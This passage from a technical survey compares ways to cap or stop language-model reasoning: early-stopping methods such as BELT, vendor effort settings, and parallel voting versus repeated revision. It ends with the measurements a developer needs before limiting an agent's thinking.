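Routing has little room to improve accuracy because these models need to think. Without thinking, they averaged 36% overall, though they scored 69% on MATH-500. Routing is more useful for saving money when it can also choose between models. Jiang and colleagues used predictions of finishing time and correctness to choose a model and a token budget for each MATH question. At hypothetical prices, this cut the average cost by 53% compared with a strong reference, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. By the rule above, the trade is worthwhile if a right answer is worth less than about 110 times the money saved per question.

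### Fixed caps, confidence and learned stopping

*Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) compares, at the same overall token saving, methods for ending a trace early. The table shows each method's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems when it used half the tokens of full thinking.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Full thinking, for comparison | 66.7% | 78.6% |
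| Fixed cap | 55.4% | 65.8% |
| DEER (stops when the model is confident in its answer) | 42.2% | 52.9% |
| CoDE-Stop (also uses confidence) | 57.1% | 61.3% |
| OS-Pruner (learned stopping) | 65.3% | 78.3% |
| BELT (learned stopping, their own method) | 65.1% | 79.0% |

A fixed cap on thinking did better than DEER on both models and better than CoDE-Stop on one. DEER and CoDE-Stop use the model's confidence to decide when to stop, but a model can be confident too early, and low confidence doesn't show whether more thinking would help. Stopping when the answer stays the same has a similar weakness, and it lowered accuracy by about two points in the study by Caldarella and colleagues.

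BELT adds a small network that uses the model's internal activity to predict four things at regular points: whether the current answer is right (stop-now accuracy), whether the final answer will be right (final accuracy), whether a right answer will appear at any later point, and whether the current answer matches the final one. A simple formula weighs these predictions against a penalty per token. When the penalty is high, the formula stops the trace where predicted final accuracy is low relative to stop-now accuracy.

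The predictions don't depend on the price, so a developer can use the same network for low-stakes and high-stakes choices and change only the formula. Ni and colleagues express the price as the gain in accuracy that a token must bring, $p/V$ in the notation above. In the invented example, this is 0.00002 for the test, within the range they studied. For the payment it is 400 times smaller, so almost any gain in accuracy justifies another token.

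At its best, BELT saved 41% of tokens on Qwen3 and 51% on OLMo with no loss of accuracy. Both are small models, and they were tested on problems with checkable answers. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of the leading commercial models don't have.

Ni and colleagues also applied the network, trained only on mathematics, to an OLMo agent in two text games. In ScienceWorld, the agent could skip 85% of its thinking without scoring lower. In ALFWorld, thinking raised the success rate from 4.5% to 33.6%, and cutting 40% of that thinking with their recommended version of BELT lowered the rate to 27.8%. The margins of error are several points wide, but a single fixed allowance would suit these two games badly.

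### Effort settings

Most users of commercial models can control thinking only through an effort setting and a hard limit on output. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) collected accuracy, token counts and late-May 2026 prices for 27 model configurations. They divided the percentage-point gain in accuracy by the factor by which tokens increased. The approximate factors below follow from their scores.

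| Model and change in effort | Benchmark | Tokens multiplied by about | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high to extra-high | GPQA Diamond | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra-high | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | MMLU-Pro | 6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | AIME 2025 | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra-high | LiveCodeBench | 3 | -0.5 |
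| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond | 2.7 | -1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.6 | +2.4 |

The two losses are weak evidence of harm. A drop of 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond is about three questions, and NVIDIA's listing for the same model shows a gain of one point for the same change. The effect on cost is much clearer. Thinking accounted for 94.7% of the total bill in the typical run with reasoning on, so tripling the thinking nearly triples the price.

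The providers' advice fits these figures. Anthropic's *Effort* recommends starting Claude Fable 5.2 at high, which already gives most of the gain in capability. It recommends extra-high only for the hardest long-running work where the developer has measured a gain, and warns that max often adds little over extra-high. Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. At low effort, Haiku 5.5 is more likely to stop early or skip a search or a check in long agent prompts. Anthropic also advises developers to retest the levels for each new model, since the same level can produce a different amount of thinking.

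OpenAI's guide, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, describes medium effort as suitable for most work and high effort as suitable for difficult debugging and planning. It recommends extra-high only when a developer's own tests show a clear benefit. Google Cloud lists medium as the default for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes the levels as relative allowances, and Anthropic warns that effort is not a strict budget. Developers who need a firm limit still have to set a cap, which may cut off some responses before the answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, because a response that runs out of tokens can cost money without showing the user anything.

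Asking for brevity in the prompt is a poor way to shorten reasoning. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that two such prompts sharply lowered accuracy on problems that normally need long traces. Their method adds a short note to the prompt, drawn from earlier solutions, about what to do, avoid and check. On mathematics, the notes cut the output of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 7,490 to 6,106 tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Results were mixed on competition problems from a separate collection. Developers who train their own models can also reward answers that stay within a stated budget, which has shortened traces far more.

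### Several traces or one long one

A developer can also spend the same tokens on several independent attempts and take the most common answer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared this method with extended thinking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 normally used 385 tokens per problem. When the researchers made it keep thinking up to 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 11.8%. When they spent the 16,000 tokens on parallel attempts, accuracy rose by 10.1%. The comparison favours voting, since the single trace had to continue long after the model would have stopped.

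In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) investigated why independent attempts beat repeated revision. They had a model either solve each problem several times independently or answer again after seeing its previous solution or all its previous solutions. Independent attempts did better in both competition mathematics and programming.

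Revised solutions did worse mainly because models explored less when they could see earlier answers. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh answer and then repeated almost the same solution as its eighth, although the right answer was 735. The longer input didn't seem to be the reason, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt left the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 61% to 63%. The vote didn't fully explain the gap either, because applying the same selection to the revised solutions did not close it.

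Gu and colleagues compared repeated revision with independent attempts using the same number of solutions but not the same number of tokens. Models thought much less when revising, so the independent attempts also used more computation. The result shows that repeatedly asking a model to revise its work is a poor way to get new ideas, but it doesn't show how much better a vote among independent attempts is when both methods use equal computation.

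Voting fails when the attempts share the same mistake. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that a vote over enough samples beats longer thinking if the samples' shared failure rate is below the failure rate at which longer thinking levels off. In its illustrative curve, one call with budget $b$ fails with probability $0.08+0.22e^{-b}$. A call with a budget of 1 fails 16.1% of the time, and a call with a budget of 3 fails 9.1% of the time. A vote among three calls with a budget of 1 each fails 6.9% of the time if their errors are independent. If the three calls always succeed or fail together on half of the questions, the vote fails 11.5% of the time, so the single longer call is better.

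Some tasks also need a long chain of thought. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on tasks that require carrying out many steps in order. Chain of thought helped a lot, while spending the same number of tokens on a vote among answers without reasoning traces helped only slightly. On other benchmarks, *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that several solutions written without a trace could beat one full trace and take less time. Parallel attempts are therefore more promising when a problem needs a fresh idea than when each step depends on the one before.

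A system could also use agreement between traces as a signal to stop. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) found that, on average, the answer that eventually won the vote first took the lead at only 31% of the longest trace's length. There is no way to be sure at that point that the lead will last, so the real saving would be smaller than this figure implies.

### Kotov's remedies for models

Kotov advised chess players to list the candidate moves first, examine each one once, and write down their chosen move as a last check. Each of these rules has a partial counterpart for models.

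A set of independent attempts is the nearest thing to a list of candidates. *HeavySkill* (2026) gave a model 16 attempts at each question and had it reason about them before answering. This consistently beat a majority vote, and the model sometimes picked out a right answer that only a few attempts had reached. When more than half the attempts were right, the final answer was right over 98% of the time. But these candidates are finished solutions, while Kotov wanted players to list moves before calculating any of them. None of these studies tested a prompt that makes a model list its options first within a single trace.

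They also did not test a rule against returning to a line of reasoning the model has already examined. Penalizing switches or deleting failed branches does not prevent such returns. A strict ban could do harm, because models sometimes leave a right answer and later come back to it.

Researchers have tested directly whether checking an answer improves it, with mixed results. In competition mathematics, Gu and colleagues found that "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to find problems in its previous response. In programming, the two prompts did about equally well. Even real error messages did not always help. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing the same test and submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. Running tests was more useful for choosing between independent programs. None of these experiments involved irreversible actions, so they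 don't show how well a final check would protect an agent from an irreversible mistake.

### What to measure before limiting an agent

A developer who wants to limit an agent's thinking needs three measurements from the agent's own tasks.

1. Stop-now and final accuracy on the same traces. Branching from saved copies of the agent's state, as suggested earlier for testing the harm from planning, gives both figures. Suppose that after 8,000 tokens, 78% of the immediate actions are right, compared with 80% after an average of 12,000 more tokens. At $10 per million tokens, those two points cost 12 cents, so continuing is worthwhile if the difference between a right and a wrong action is more than $6.

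2. The share of runs that reach the limit without a decision. If a lower cap raises this share, the agent may need more room or training to finish sooner. The developer should count these runs separately from wrong decisions.

3. Agreement between repeated runs of the same task. If the wrong runs disagree with each other, a vote may help. If they agree on the same wrong action, the agent needs new information, such as a test result or a person's advice. Repeated runs also show whether one cap can fit them all. In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, the overthinking ratios of two traces from the same model on the same question differed by 20 percentage points on average.

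These measurements take many runs. If 10% of decisions change between right and wrong when the agent continues, 200 pairs give a margin of error of about 4.4 points, too wide to detect the two-point gain in the example. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is still about two points. If an action can't be undone, the developer has to make these measurements in a simulation or on a copy of the system.
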